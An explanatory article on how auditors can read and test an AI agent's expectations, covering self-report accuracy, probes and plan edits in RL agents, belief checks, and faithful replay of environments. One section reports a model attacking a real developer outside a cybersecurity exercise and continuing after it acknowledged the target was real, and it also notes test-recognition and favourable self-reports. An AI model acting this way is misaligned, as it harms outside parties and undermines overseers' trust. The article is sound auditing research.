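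Asking a model for a forecast can also change its decision. In one case, a model was at a bin where it had just seen the CD it needed. It forecast that going to the same bin would reveal the CD, though the move would do nothing. With the forecast, its rating for that move rose from 6.82 to 7.47 out of 9, and it no longer chose to pick up the CD.

### Self-reports compared with measured behaviour

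Auditors can also ask a model what it would do in situations they can't test. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared such answers with measured behaviour in nine evaluations. They used nine language models, three of them both with and without written reasoning, for 12 versions in total. One evaluation measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user disagrees, with a separate rate for each academic subject. They then calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the predictions don't help tell high rates from low ones.

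| Information given | Who or what the prediction is about | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's measured behaviour in other situations | The model itself | 0.19 |
| The model's measured behaviour in other situations | The same model, predicted by another model | 0.28 |
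| Exact test questions | The model itself | 0.24 |
| Exact test questions | AI agents in general | 0.28 |

With the exact questions, the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance, so asking about the model itself brought no detectable benefit. The average of other models' answers about themselves correlated better with the model's behaviour (0.35), and the average of their measured behaviour correlated better still (0.53). If a model's answer fits other models nearly as well as it fits that model, it is poor evidence of what that particular model expects.

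The wording did affect how favourable the answers were. When models had only a description, they predicted harmful behaviour 15 percentage points less often for themselves than for AI agents in general. A model's statement that it would not do something harmful is therefore little reassurance. Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The training improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the models were partly describing their earlier behaviour.

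The results don't rule out self-knowledge. After Blandfort and Pawar removed what the behaviour of other models could predict, the answers based on exact questions still correlated with behaviour at 0.12. In long tasks with tools, the models saw only the opening situation, which made prediction harder. All these predictions were also about rates across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a network may not represent such a rate anywhere while it answers one question, whereas it does represent its response to a single prompt. An expectation about the current episode is more like a response to a single prompt than a rate across many situations.

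### Evidence for limited self-knowledge

Experiments on single prompts give more positive results. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, asked models to predict a word in their next answer or their eventual choice in a moral dilemma, without first writing out their reasoning. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's explanations help predict its answers. In one task, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model then predicts what the first would say about a slightly different patient. The explanations reduced the second model's errors by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer. This advantage appeared in all five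 model families. Although the explanations helped on average, between 5% and 15% of them misled every model that used them to make predictions.

Changing a model's internal state provides more direct evidence. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added a concept's activity pattern to a model's network and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials, and it never reported one in 100 trials without an injection. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's answer. The model normally called the word an accident, but if Lindsey had also injected the matching concept beforehand, it said it had meant to write the word. This suggests that the model uses its earlier internal state to answer, but it also shows that an intervention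 can produce a false report of an intention.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) offer a simpler explanation for the detections, which is that a model may notice only that something is unusual. They used prompts to push four open models towards a concept without directly changing the models' internal activity, and the models often reported an injection anyway. Singh and colleagues could not run this test on Lindsey's Claude models. They also re-examined experiments in which models predict labels based on their own hidden activity, and found that simple classifiers with access only to the input did as well. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports another negative result, in which two small models that learned from records of each other's behaviour predicted one another as well as each predicted itself. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls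 the evidence mixed.

An auditor can make the same kind of comparison for a forecast about a single episode. If the warehouse robot ran on a language model and reported an 80% chance of arriving in time, the auditor could give the robot's history to a different model and ask it for the robot's chances. A similar answer would mean that the robot's report could have come from the history alone, without access to the expectation behind its actions. It wouldn't show that the report was false, because both models might have estimated the chances well.

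### Comparing the places to look

Each source of evidence about an agent's expectation requires different access and can mislead in its own way.

| What the auditor reads | Access needed | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Value estimate | The output of the value network | Different futures can have the same value |
| Belief map | The whole training process, preferably in a task small enough for tables | With neural networks, the map may differ from what the agent uses |
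| Separate reward predictions | The ability to retrain the agent | Averages hide alternative futures and events without rewards |
| Event predictions learned separately | Recorded experience and the agent's policy | The predictor may know more than the agent, or less |
| Plan from a search | The agent's search and its model of the environment | The agent may drop the plan after one step |
| Hidden activity | The inside of the network | Information may be present that the agent doesn't use |
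| Written forecast | The agent's text | Writing the forecast can change the decision |
| Answer about its own behaviour | Permission to question the agent | The answer may describe AI agents in general, and too favourably |

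## Testing whether the agent acts on the expectation

Even if an auditor reads an expectation correctly, the agent may not use it. Suppose a probe of the invented warehouse robot's network indicates that the robot expects a forklift to block the left aisle, and the robot then turns right. It may be avoiding the forklift, or it may always turn right at this junction. To find out, the auditor has to change the expectation, either by editing the network's activity or by giving the robot different information, and see whether the robot still turns right. Either method needs a comparison, because almost any disturbance can change what an agent does.

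### When the value estimate and the actions disagree

Some agents use the value estimate to choose their actions, and others don't. An agent that always picks the action with the highest action value can't act against its own estimates. Many other agents have two parts, an actor that chooses the actions and a critic that produces the value estimate. During training, an action becomes more likely if its result is better than the critic's estimate. After training, the actor no longer needs the critic, so an auditor could replace every value estimate with zero without changing the agent's behavior.

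In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) found that the two parts can learn different things. They trained agents of this kind on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

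They then tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The value estimate was much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The critic therefore predicted a large return beside the end wall even when no coin was there.

Next, the researchers made the end wall passable. In a typical episode, the value estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall. An agent acting on that estimate would have stopped there, or come back after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right.

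It is hard to say what this agent expects. The critic, which is the part trained to predict reward, predicts one at the wall, but anyone who concluded that the agent expects a reward there would wrongly predict that it would stop. The agent moves as if it expects a reward beyond the wall, but nobody has found such a prediction in the network. There may not be one, because the actor only has to choose a movement based on an image, and it can habitually move right without predicting anything. The safest description is that the critic predicts a reward at the wall and the actor doesn't act on that prediction.

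An auditor who watched only ordinary levels would have missed the disagreement. In those levels, moving right and heading for the wall are the same action, so the value estimate would seem to explain the agent's behaviour. The experiment worked because the passable wall made the two explanations predict different actions. It doesn't show how often actors and critics disagree in other agents, but it is reason enough not to treat a critic's output as the agent's motive without testing it.

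### A plan inside a Sokoban agent

The CoinRun researchers changed the agent's environment. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) instead edited an agent's network. Their agent plays Sokoban on an 8-by-8 board, where it must push four boxes onto four targets and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. It has no separate model of the game and no built-in search. Its network has three layers and does three rounds of computation before each move. Each layer keeps a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square.

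Bush and colleagues suspected that this memory contained a plan. For each square, they looked in the memory for the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each direction had five possible values: up, down, left, right and never.

The correct labels came from watching the rest of the episode, so nobody can label a position until the episode is over. If the agent next enters a square from the left at step 14, the label for that square at step 10 is "left". If it doesn't return after that, the label from then on is "never".

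The researchers then trained linear probes to predict these labels. For each possible answer, a probe multiplies each of a square's 32 numbers by a weight and adds up the results. It then predicts the answer with the highest total. With only 160 weights, a probe is too simple to compute a route itself. For comparison, the researchers trained similar probes on the board alone. They used a score that counts all five answers equally, since a probe could otherwise score well by nearly always predicting "never". On episodes not used in training, the probes given the memory did far better than those given only the board.

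The baseline is weak because it receives only one square of the board, or a 3-by-3 patch in another version, and can't solve puzzles. A more powerful program given the whole board might predict many of the agent's moves. But the comparison shows that the network has computed something that the board doesn't display directly.

When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, its network did 15 more rounds of computation, and the moves decoded by the probes matched its later behaviour more and more closely. One would expect this of an agent that improves its plan as it computes.

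All of this evidence is weak in the same way, because the labels record what the agent did, not what it planned. If the agent plans to push a box left and later changes its mind, the label won't match the original plan, and a probe that read that plan correctly would be scored as wrong. A probe can also score well without finding a plan. Suppose the warehouse robot always turns left when its battery is low. A probe could then predict left turns from the battery level in the robot's memory, even if the robot never plans ahead. We can find out whether the agent uses what the probe reads only by changing the agent's memory.

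### Editing the decoded plan

A linear probe also provides a way to make that change. Its 32 weights for an answer, such as "never", describe a direction in the memory. Adding these weights to the memory at a square makes the probe more likely to give that answer there:

g′ = g + w

Here g is the memory at the square, w is the set of weights for the chosen answer, and g′ is the edited memory. If the agent plans with this information, the edit should change its route.

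Bush and colleagues designed two sets of levels, each level with a short route and a long one. In one set, the routes led the agent to the boxes, and in the other, they led one box to a target. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers added "never" to squares along the short route at every step, and they added the direction of the long route at its start until the agent had made that move. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Rotating and reflecting the 25 designs in each set produced 200 levels. As a control, they made the same edits with random weights of similar size.

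| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe weights | Agent's route: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits, used as a control, sent the agent the long way in about 30% of cases, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short route can put it off. The results also varied widely from one set of random weights to another. The 56.2% result for first-layer edits to the box's route is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears, but the third-layer result, 80.6% against 4.1%, is strong evidence. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also switched to the long route after the edit, which suggests that the agent had formed a new plan and wasn't just being pushed off course at each step.

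These edits show that the agent acts on its predictions of its own moves and of where they will push the boxes, but not that it expects to succeed. The claim about the warehouse robot is harder to test this way because it gives a probability and depends on forklifts that the robot doesn't control, whereas in Sokoban nothing moves unless the agent moves it. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a second game and a second type of network, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

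An auditor could still use the method to test part of the claim. After training a probe to detect whether the robot expects a forklift in the left aisle, the auditor would add the probe's weights for "forklift" at the junction and count right turns. The auditor would then compare that count with the counts from random edits of the same size and from placebo replays, which continue from the same moment with nothing changed.

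### Agents whose correct belief can be calculated

A method for reading expectations, such as a belief map, is easier to judge when the right answer is already known. In a small world where the agent can't see everything, Bayes' rule gives something close to that answer, which is the belief the agent ought to have.

Return to the junction where a hidden forklift blocks the left aisle in one of every six runs. Suppose the robot now hears a warning tone in every run with a forklift and in one in ten of the others. After the tone, the probability of a forklift is

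(1/6 × 1) / (1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 0.1) = 2/3

The robot arrives in time in 30% of left-turn runs with the forklift and 90% of those without it. Given the evidence, the chance of a forklift is 2/3, so the robot's chance of arriving in time after a left turn falls from 0.8 to 2/3 × 0.3 + 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.5. If a right turn gives a 0.6 chance whether or not there is a forklift, a robot that uses the evidence well should switch to turning right.

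Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, looked for such beliefs in networks with a memory. In their simplest task, the agent sees at the start whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end of a corridor, and must remember this while walking there. They measured how much information the network's hidden state contained about the correct belief. With a corridor of 50 squares, the maximum was 6.67 bits, and the best networks reached about 6.5. No network with less than 5 bits achieved the highest possible return. The information also rose with performance in tasks where the agent could never be certain of its position.

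The researchers then added variables that had nothing to do with the task. Over training, the hidden state contained less and less information about them. But with four such variables, it still contained more information about the irrelevant variables than about the relevant ones, because there was more to know about them. An auditor can therefore find a lot of information that has no bearing on a network's decisions. Lambrechts and colleagues measured how closely the hidden states and beliefs were related but didn't edit the hidden states, so their results don't establish that the networks act on these beliefs.

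Bayes' rule gives only the belief the agent should have. If a probe's reading differs from it, either the probe or the agent is wrong. The comparison is most useful for agents that act almost perfectly in tasks that can't be solved without the right belief.

Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared stated beliefs with both the evidence and the agent's actions in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*. In one of their tasks, a model has to find a red cylinder under one of four cups. If the cylinder isn't under cup 1 or cup 3, it is equally likely to be under cup 2 or cup 4. Before each action, the model lists the answers that are still possible. It then either lifts another cup or gives its final answer, and it is told to answer only once the evidence identifies the cup.

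Three untrained models often broke this rule. Sin and colleagues looked at turns across three sets of tasks where the evidence was insufficient and the model's own note still listed several possibilities. The models gave a final answer anyway on 3% to 68% of these turns.

The researchers used the exact probabilities to train the models to continue or stop at the right time. The reward depended on the action and the evidence, not on the note. Afterwards, the models answered on only 0.1% to 2.2% of such turns, but their notes did not become consistently more accurate. For one model, the share of notes that listed exactly the right possibilities fell from 46.8% to 41.0% on games like those in training, while its success rate rose from 24.5% to 36.2%. Rewarding only the note left that model's success rate almost unchanged at 24.6%. An agent can therefore start acting in line with its stated belief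 without the belief becoming more accurate.

Closer agreement still doesn't prove that the note guides the action, since both might come from the same hidden calculation. An auditor could test this by changing "cups 2, 4" to "cup 4" in the note and seeing whether the model then answers too soon.

### Training a belief or preference into an agent

Designers can also obtain a known answer by training the agent to produce it. *Belief-Grounded Networks for Accelerated Robot Learning under Partial Observability* (2020) describes agents that learn in simulation both to perform a task and to reconstruct the correct belief. Once trained, they can run on a physical robot without being given the belief. The designer knows what belief the network learned to reproduce, but still has to test whether the robot's actions depend on it.

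Researchers could also train a preference into one copy of a model but not another, then check whether a method for reading expectations or preferences can tell the copies apart. But training might instil a different preference from the one intended. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. If the researchers had recorded "prefers lines" as the right answer, they would have marked the correct reading, "prefers yellow", as a mistake.

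Such test cases therefore need their own checks, using choices that separate the intended preference from similar ones. More varied training also helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent far more likely to pursue the coin itself.

If a method can't find a belief in a small network that must have one to solve its task, there is little reason to trust it on a warehouse robot. Success on a constructed case like this is weaker evidence that the method will work on the robot, because researchers can list every hidden possibility in a constructed world, or at least approximate the correct belief, and nobody can do that for a busy warehouse. A belief that someone deliberately trained into an agent may also be easier to find than one the agent picked up by itself.

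Sin and colleagues' trained models also waited longer for evidence in simulated kitchen tasks, which were not part of the training. For the model described above, the share of answers given too early fell from 61.8% to 21.8%. But the researchers had no exact probabilities for these tasks, so they could not check whether the models' notes were right.

### A model that continued after learning that its target was real

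With a language model, an auditor can try to change the expectation by changing what the model reads. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, did this after an incident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity exercise with internet access, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on a real software developer unconnected to the exercise. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts 9 of 43 runs in which the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations.

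In its written reasoning, the model had described the developer as a simulated character. This suggests an innocent explanation, that the model thought it was in a test and nobody could get hurt. If so, convincing evidence that the developer was real should have stopped it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this in October by replaying the incident (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). On long tasks, the model periodically summarises its progress and continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before a key step, removed wording that misleadingly called real people simulated, and added up to 16 statements indicating that the developer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. The model continued from this edited summary with simulated tools, so its actions could not reach anyone. In separate runs, the researchers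 asked it directly about the same situation.

The added information changed the model's answers. With about four additions, it said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But even with all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs, which shows that the summary could affect what the model did.

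This is strong evidence against the innocent explanation. If the model had attacked because it believed the developer was simulated, the attacks should have become less common as its answers changed. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model used motivated reasoning, reaching conclusions that allowed it to finish the task. When they asked whether the developer was real, all the clearly invalid arguments they found favoured the conclusion that the developer was simulated. For example, the model treated signs that the developer used an AI coding assistant as evidence that the developer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants.

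The replay doesn't establish what the model believed while it was acting. In one experiment, the researchers asked the model about the developer after every turn. As the task went on, the model said more often that the developer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. So an answer given at the start may not describe the model's belief ten turns later. The answers and the written reasoning both come from the model, and the researchers had no independent way to verify them.

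Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently continued the attack in situations where, if asked, they said that it would harm real people. When the researchers instead asked whether the developer was real, only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 still showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued the attack, but it more often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, so its restraint may partly reflect an ability to recognise tests.

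## Returning the environment and the agent to an earlier state

To replay the Mythos 5 incident, the researchers needed little more than a saved summary of the model's progress and a set of simulated tools. An auditor studying the hypothetical warehouse robot at its junction has to restore the shelves, the forklifts and the robot's memory to their earlier state. Environments differ in how much access they give for doing this. From the weakest access to the strongest, an auditor may be able to reset the environment to a starting state, choose the random seed for the reset, re-execute recorded actions, restore a saved snapshot, or set any state by hand.

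### Resets and random seeds

Nearly every training environment has a reset, and using it takes very little effort. The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which runs old Atari games for research, has a reset command that works from outside the game. According to Farama's *Environment Specifications*, this command is separate from the console's own reset switch, so a player can't restart an episode by pressing buttons. But a reset returns the environment only to the start of an episode. If the warehouse robot reaches the junction with the relevant history in one of every 50 episodes, collecting 200 runs from there would take about 10,000 episodes.

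A seed makes an episode repeatable. Programs take their "random" numbers from a fixed sequence, called a random stream, and the seed determines which sequence. Atari games have no randomness, and Farama notes that an agent can therefore score very well by memorising a series of button presses. To prevent this, ALE by default has a 0.25 probability on each frame of repeating the previous action, whatever the agent chose. With the same seed, the repeats fall on the same frames.

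Choosing a seed is easy, but it may not control everything that varies. *Reproducibility and Determinism*, part of the documentation for the robot simulation toolkit Isaac Lab, guarantees identical results only on the same hardware and simulator version, and not for cloth or soft objects. Changing physical properties during a run can also change the order in which the graphics processor does its calculations. This causes tiny rounding differences, which can grow until two runs with the same seed diverge.

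### Re-executing the recorded actions

An auditor with a recording can reach the junction again by resetting the environment and feeding it the same actions, without a snapshot and without running the agent. The replay fails if the environment responds differently the second time. In ALE with a new seed, for example, each button change has a 75% chance of taking effect on time, so the chance that all ten changes in a recording do so is only 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%.

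The method can work well in more predictable environments. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) re-ran coding agents' recorded commands in new containers, which are isolated environments with their own files and programs. In 707 of 708 cases, every command returned the same success or error code as in the recording. This is good evidence that the commands ran as before, though matching codes don't prove that the files were identical.

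Re-execution takes longer as the recording gets longer. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that it took an average of 14.2 seconds to return a coding agent to an earlier point. About half of that time went on repeating commands, and most of the rest on restarting the agent's software. Re-execution can also repeat effects outside the environment, such as sending an email or placing an order.

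### Restoring a snapshot

A snapshot is a saved copy of the state that lets the auditor return to the middle of an episode without repeating the beginning. When a snapshot fails, it has usually left something out. Farama's *Source code for shimmy.atari_env*, which connects ALE to other software, offers snapshots with or without the random number generator. The default leaves it out, and according to a note in the code, restoring such a snapshot does not give an identical environment.

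Returning a physics simulator exactly to an earlier state requires more than positions and velocities. MuJoCo's *Simulation*, the documentation of a simulator widely used in robotics, also lists the time, the internal state of motors and plugins, stored samples of delayed signals, and any controls or forces the user has applied. The list includes the accelerations from the previous step, which MuJoCo uses as a first guess when it calculates contacts. Leaving out this guess has a negligible effect on a single step, but in many systems the difference grows exponentially and the trajectories soon separate. If the auditor copies the whole set, the next steps are identical to the original ones.

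For an agent that works on a computer, a snapshot has to cover both the files and the memory of running programs. Dong and colleagues explain that restoring only the files leaves running programs with data in memory that is no longer on the disk, while restoring only the memory leaves them working on files that have changed since the snapshot. DeltaBox therefore saves both together in a pause between two actions. It stores only what has changed since the last snapshot, which in their coding tasks averaged 12.2% of the memory and about 0.005% of the files.

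Dong and colleagues report that DeltaBox restores a state in 1.86 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.4 to 2.6 seconds for the systems they tested that save a whole virtual machine. A thousand restores would take about two seconds with DeltaBox, between 7 and 43 minutes with the virtual-machine systems, and nearly four hours with re-execution.

According to *TenonAgent* (2026), restoring files alone is enough when every action runs as a new process that ends completely, everything that later actions need is in designated folders, and the agent's conversation is stored elsewhere. If a task needs a server running in the background, TenonAgent keeps the whole environment running instead of trying to rebuild it.

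### Setting a state by hand

Some simulators let an auditor set the simulator to any state. MuJoCo has a function that sets positions, velocities and time, and it takes no more computation than restoring a snapshot. With this access, an auditor could test the warehouse robot at a junction it has never visited. The auditor could also place the hidden forklift from the earlier example in the left aisle in one sixth of the runs. This would measure the robot's chances given its history, which restoring a single moment can't do.

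The auditor may create a state that the agent could never have reached. Some of these states are physically impossible, such as a box halfway inside a shelf. Others are physically possible but conflict with the robot's memory, such as a forklift in an aisle that the robot saw was empty one step earlier. No real run combines that memory with that aisle, so the robot's network has never learned what to predict there. Its value estimate might be absurd, but that would not be evidence about what the robot expects in ordinary operation. The same problem arises if the robot's memory is empty in the middle of a route.

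Editing an agent's history can cause the same mismatch. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) considers an agent that makes an error and damages its environment. If a researcher deletes the error from the history but leaves the damage, the agent faces a combination that no real run would produce. Making the change earlier and letting the agent experience the consequences can reduce this risk. The auditor could restore the warehouse to a moment before the robot can see the aisle, place the forklift in the aisle, and let the robot drive up to the junction.

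### What else has to come back

The visible world is often the easiest part to restore. The table lists other things that can affect what happens next.

| What to restore | What can happen if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Position in each random stream | Forklifts appear at different moments |
| Clocks | Time limits and login sessions expire too early or too late |
| Running programs and open connections | The robot waits for a reply that never comes |
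| Data on remote servers | An order appears as finished before the robot has started it |
| Other agents | A second robot carries on from its later position or plan |
| The audited agent's memory or context | The robot forgets what it has seen, or remembers a future that has not happened |

Open connections are difficult to restore because the other end may have changed since the earlier state was saved. DeltaBox keeps the agent's connections to its language model in a separate process, which continues running while the rest of the environment is restored. But it can't undo a change to a remote database unless the remote service provides a way to do so, such as cancelling the transaction.

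When the environment contains other agents, their earlier states have to be restored too. In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026), a transport error stopped one run of a simulated society of language-model agents. The researchers ran it again with the same models, prompts and seeds, but the new run differed from the completed part of the original. They replaced the whole run, because joining the new ending to the old beginning would have produced a history that never occurred.

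The audited agent's memory needs particular care, because some recovery tools change it on purpose. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves an agent's context together with the files in its workspace, so that a stuck agent can return to an earlier point. It reuses the earlier outputs from its log instead of repeating the commands, so network requests do not go out twice, but it can't reverse those already sent. It also adds notes about the failed attempt to the restored context. These notes help the agent finish its task, but they would spoil an audit, because a robot that has just read that the left aisle was blocked no longer has the expectation it had at the junction.

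### Identical snapshots that did not repeat the original run

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether a snapshot that looks complete reproduces the original run. They used AgentCE-Bench, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent calls software tools, and added their own snapshot system. To check a snapshot, they restored five copies and compared their hashes. A hash is a short value calculated from data, and in practice any change to the data changes it. The check detected all 45 small changes that the researchers made deliberately, but it could not detect anything that the snapshot had left out.

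They then made tool calls fail at random, at a rate of 5% or 20%, and continued from 24 different states. A fixed script chose the actions, so no language model could add variation. The table shows how many states had continuations that differed.

| Comparison | 5% failure rate | 20% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two new runs with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Original run and a state rebuilt by re-executing the actions | 0 | 0 |
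| Five restored copies with one another | 0 | 0 |
| Original run and a restored copy | 9 | 20 |
| Original run and a restored copy with the random stream's position | 0 | 0 |
| Final scores, in any of these comparisons | 0 | 0 |

The copies agreed with one another but did not match the original run. Suppose each step of the warehouse robot's run uses one random number to decide whether a forklift crosses the aisle, and the robot reaches the junction after 25 steps. The original run continues with the 26th number, but a restored copy in a process that starts from the same seed continues with the first. Every copy then meets the same forklifts, so the restoration seems to repeat exactly, even though the original robot met different ones.

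Pakhomov and Nijkamp calculated how often the continuations would have differed if their random numbers had been unrelated. They got about 45% of states at the lower failure rate and 84% at the higher one, close to the 38% and 83% they observed. Using the same seed at the wrong position in the random number stream was therefore hardly better than using unrelated seeds. Saving the stream's position and restoring it before each continuation removed every difference.

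None of this affected the final score, because the script retried failed calls until they succeeded. The same could happen with the robot if it waits for a forklift to pass and still arrives within 60 steps. An auditor who compared only arrivals would conclude that the restoration was perfect, even though the robot had seen and done different things on the way.

The exact figures depend on the set-up, but the basic finding is the same whether all states share one seed or each has its own. With a single shared seed, the copies differed from the original run in 18 and 24 of the 24 states. Pakhomov and Nijkamp chose the version with one seed per state as their main result after seeing both. Their experiment doesn't show how much such differences would change a language model's behaviour, because it didn't include one.

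### What to compare

Restored states can also differ in ways that a comparison misses. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) studied this in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps with user accounts and databases. They re-executed the recorded code from all 71 failed runs in a collection made with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A replay passed if the printed output, database changes and test results all matched the recording.

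Only 42 of the 71 replays passed. When Liu and Lu also reset the random number generator before every step, 68 passed. Most of the improvement came from removing a trivial difference in the printed expiry time of a login, which was the first mismatch in 25 of the 29 replays that had failed. When Liu and Lu let these 25 replays run to the end, 24 matched the recording in both the databases and the test results, and one did not finish. In four other replays, the output and the test results matched but the databases contained different data.

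The printed text was therefore too strict a test in some cases and too weak in others. An auditor still can't ignore the text, because a live agent might read the expiry time and act on it.

In one run with repeated logins, resetting the generator before every step also made the final login token identical to the first. When Liu and Lu logged out and then tried the first token, AppWorld rejected it. Without the extra resets, the tokens differed and the first one still worked. Both versions had passed every check until then. It is safer to restore the saved position of the random stream than to keep setting it back to the beginning. It is also safer to compare what happens after the restored moment as well as the moment itself.

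Sometimes the environment isn't restored at all. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into AppWorld, it kept using the databases already in memory and gave no error message. They noticed only because they compared fingerprints of the data. They also criticise an earlier study that rebuilt AppWorld states at 590 points and checked them with a hash of the commands. Identical commands can lead to different states, so the hash showed only that the commands were the same.

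### Running the live-versus-restored check

For the warehouse robot, an auditor with full access to a simulated warehouse could run the check as follows.

1. Save a snapshot at the junction, let the original run continue, and record every observation, action and reward.
2. Restore the snapshot in a new process and apply the recorded actions. Any difference comes from the environment, because the robot isn't choosing.
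3. Restore it again and let the robot choose. If the environment passed the previous step, a new difference points to the robot's memory or to randomness in its choices.
4. Repeat this at junctions from many episodes, and count the restorations that fail or crash.
5. Move one box on purpose and confirm that the comparison detects it.

How closely a restored run must match the original depends on the claim. A claim about one particular run, such as that the robot would have met the same forklift if it had turned right, requires exact repetition, including the random stream. The claim that the robot has a 0.8 chance of arriving in time requires only the same distribution, so restored runs must arrive in time as often as original runs do from the same kind of moment. To test this, the auditor would decide in advance how large a gap is acceptable, then compare the two arrival rates over many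 episodes.

A restoration can fail the first standard and still be good enough for the second. In a version of their experiment without seeds, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that restored copies differed from the original run in 11 and 19 of the 24 states, while two ordinary runs from the same states differed from each other in 13 and 18. The restored copies therefore differed from the original about as often as another ordinary run would have. This comparison shows why a mismatch needs a baseline, although it doesn't prove that the distributions were equal.

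Exact restoration can interfere with measuring a probability. If the auditor restores the random stream before every run, a robot with a fixed policy will do the same thing each time, and 200 runs will provide no more information than one. The auditor should restore the stream for the check, then give each repeated run its own random numbers.

The auditor should report the result as a rate and state what was compared and for how long. For example, "In 23 of 24 restored states, positions, observations and rewards matched the original run for 60 steps." If the states were a random sample, even a perfect result on 24 of them would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%.

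### When the language model itself does not repeat

An agent that runs on a language model may continue differently even after a perfect restoration. Most models have a temperature setting that controls how randomly they choose each word. Answers often vary even at temperature 0, where a model should always choose the most probable word. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that at temperature 0, gpt-4o-mini gave different outputs to identical prompts about a quarter of the time, and llama3.1-8b did so less than a tenth of the time.

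One cause is that a provider processes requests from many customers together. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that the size of this batch affects the calculation, and that computers round differently when they add numbers in a different order. If two words are almost equally probable, the rounding can determine which one the model picks, and every later word depends on that choice. Providers may also replace the underlying software or update the model without notice, according to *Belief-State Engine* (2026). An unannounced update is a bigger problem for an audit than random variation, because the agent that made the original decision may no longer be available.

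*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much the probabilities of individual words varied between runs. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A model that is undecided between left and right is therefore more likely to change its answer when rerun than one that strongly prefers left, and auditors are most likely to be interested in the undecided cases.

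Running the model on one's own hardware makes exact repetition more likely but doesn't guarantee it. In Gonuguntla's experiment, each model continued its own run from a rebuilt state at temperature 0. One model took a different action at some point in 90% to 96% of these continuations, and another did so in about half. Both ran on the researcher's own graphics card, but they differed in size and in how their weights were stored, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. *Causal Agent Replay* reports exact repetition from a local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that all 34 calls to a model they controlled repeated exactly, while none of four repeated calls to a hosted model did. The hosted sample is very small, and those calls used a temperature of 1.0, so repetition depended on the provider using the seed.

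An auditor can still return a hosted agent to the exact junction by replaying the recorded answers up to that point and calling the model only afterwards. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a system that does this and stops as soon as a request differs from the recording. It reproduced the recorded history exactly in all 1,608 attempts. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that a fixed list of recorded replies isn't enough if the agent sends a tool a new request after the junction, so the auditor needs either a working copy of the tool or a rule for unmatched requests.

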